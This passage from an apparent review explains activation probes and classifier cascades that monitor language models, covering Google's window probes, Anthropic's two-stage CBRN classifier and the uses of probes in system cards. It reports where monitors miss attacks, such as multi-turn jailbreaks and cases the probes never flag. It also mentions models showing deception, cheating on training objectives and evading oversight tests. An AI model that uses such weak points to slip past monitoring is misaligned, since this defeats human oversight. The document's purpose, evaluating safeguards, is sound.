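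Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but gives a long prompt more chances to raise a false alarm. If each separate window of ten harmless tokens had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, a 1,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm about 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 9% of the time. A highest-token probe with twenty sets of weights flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

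The researchers chose the window probe for further tests. It uses learned weights to average the scores within each window, then takes the highest average. The averaging reduces the effect of any one odd token. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs also worked, but training cost 22 times as much.

Neither change solved the problem of conversations that begin innocently and become harmful over several turns. The window probe missed about a quarter of these attacks, although its training data included similar ones, and the separate language model missed about half as many.

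The researchers chose thresholds using a weighted average of the error rates. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a security question that resembled an attack. The weighting suits a service where nearly all requests are harmless, but the average can hide a serious failure. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, yet its weighted error was 3.53%, compared with 2.64% for the window probe.

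Running the probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as running the language models. A cascade of the window probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped. Past a certain point, sending more cases to the language model made the results worse.

Google used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini, but the error rates come from test sets. The harmless short prompts in those sets included real traffic with personal details removed, while experts or language models wrote the attacks. If the same rates held in deployment and one request in 10,000 were an attack, about 1.3% of the requests the window probe flagged would be attacks.

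The training data for monitoring probes is almost always synthetic, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026). The paper measures how many examples a probe needs to get half of the available improvement. The concept and the data split together explained 42% to 45% of the variation in that number. The language model that generated the examples, the model being probed and the level of detail in the prompt explained less than 10%. A developer therefore can't assume that enough data for one concept will be enough for another.

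### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that reads the activations of every layer at once and scores each token as the model writes. The system keeps a running average of the scores, so one high-scoring token is not enough to trigger it.

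Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may open with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

where z_t is the smoothed score at token t, the sum runs over all the tokens s that the probe scores, and τ is a constant, which they set to 1. A token with a score of 5 then has about 22,000 times the weight of a token with a score of −5. The probe can give the harmless opening a low score at almost no cost, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange is heavily penalised.

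The probe takes very little computation. On a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog put the extra computation for a standalone classifier at about 25%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts it at about 1% for the new two-stage system.

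In tests on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get past the safeguards, roughly 1.4% obtained harmful content without triggering the probe. At the threshold used, the probe would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe did almost as well as a classifier built from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific questions.

Combining a probe with a language-model classifier worked better than using either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers, so one could more often correct the other's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which inflates the measured performance, but equal weights did nearly as well.

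The final system sends suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier and decides using a weighted sum in which the probe's score gets 55% of the weight. Anthropic compared it with three earlier systems. The last column counts serious failures, in which a single approach obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computation (previous generation = 100) | Real traffic refused (%) | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts |
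|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073 | 0.019 |
| One large classifier | 150 | 0.038 | 0.009 |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

The probe saved a lot of computation, but the evidence that it also made the system harder to defeat is weak. Testers found only one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the failure rate of the two-stage system without a probe, they would have found 1.7 serious failures in that many attempts, so the difference could easily be chance. The system with the probe also refused more traffic than the one without it.

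The traffic figures for the new system come from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which it scored conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passed on. The exchanges weren't labelled, but if almost all of them were harmless, the false-alarm rate can't have been much above 0.05%. The figures don't limit the share of harmful exchanges that the system missed. Cunningham and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed conference, but reviewers can't normally audit a company's traffic.

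### Probes in system cards

The system card for Claude Opus 5, the report published with the model, describes the same two-stage design for cyberattacks. A probe screens all traffic, and its output and that of a trained language model together determine whether to block a conversation. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks by agents. The card gives results only for the safeguards as a whole, so they don't show how much the probe contributed.

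Anthropic also used probes to collect test data for the card. To measure how often the safeguards blocked searches for security flaws, it sampled traffic from its "monitoring linear probes" and had a language model grade the sample. This is an efficient way to find rare examples, but if the sample contained only traffic the probes had flagged, the test could not measure how the safeguards handled cases the probes missed.

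According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company added probes, which it calls activation classifiers, to detect cyber abuse in GPT-5.6. The document gives no error rates for them but acknowledges that OpenAI's safeguards may sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the cyber safeguards on the Sol version block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. That figure doesn't show how many of the extra blocks were false alarms. Users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, which makes a false alarm less disruptive.

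Developers also read activations to look for misbehaviour by the model itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using several such methods in the alignment assessment, including features from sparse autoencoders. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic automatically sampled transcripts from that model's training and checked them for features linked to deception, cheating on the training objective and awareness of being tested. Interpreting these features raises similar problems to interpreting probes, although the features are not probes in the strict sense.

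As with lie detectors, a flag from such a feature can be a good reason to read a transcript, but it doesn't prove that the model was deceptive. Treating the absence of a flag as evidence of honesty requires knowing how often the feature misses deception, which is much harder to measure than how often it raises false alarms on harmless chat.

Interest in using probes to monitor deployed models is growing as other forms of monitoring become less dependable. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company named activation monitoring as one possible addition to its current checks of the model's written reasoning.
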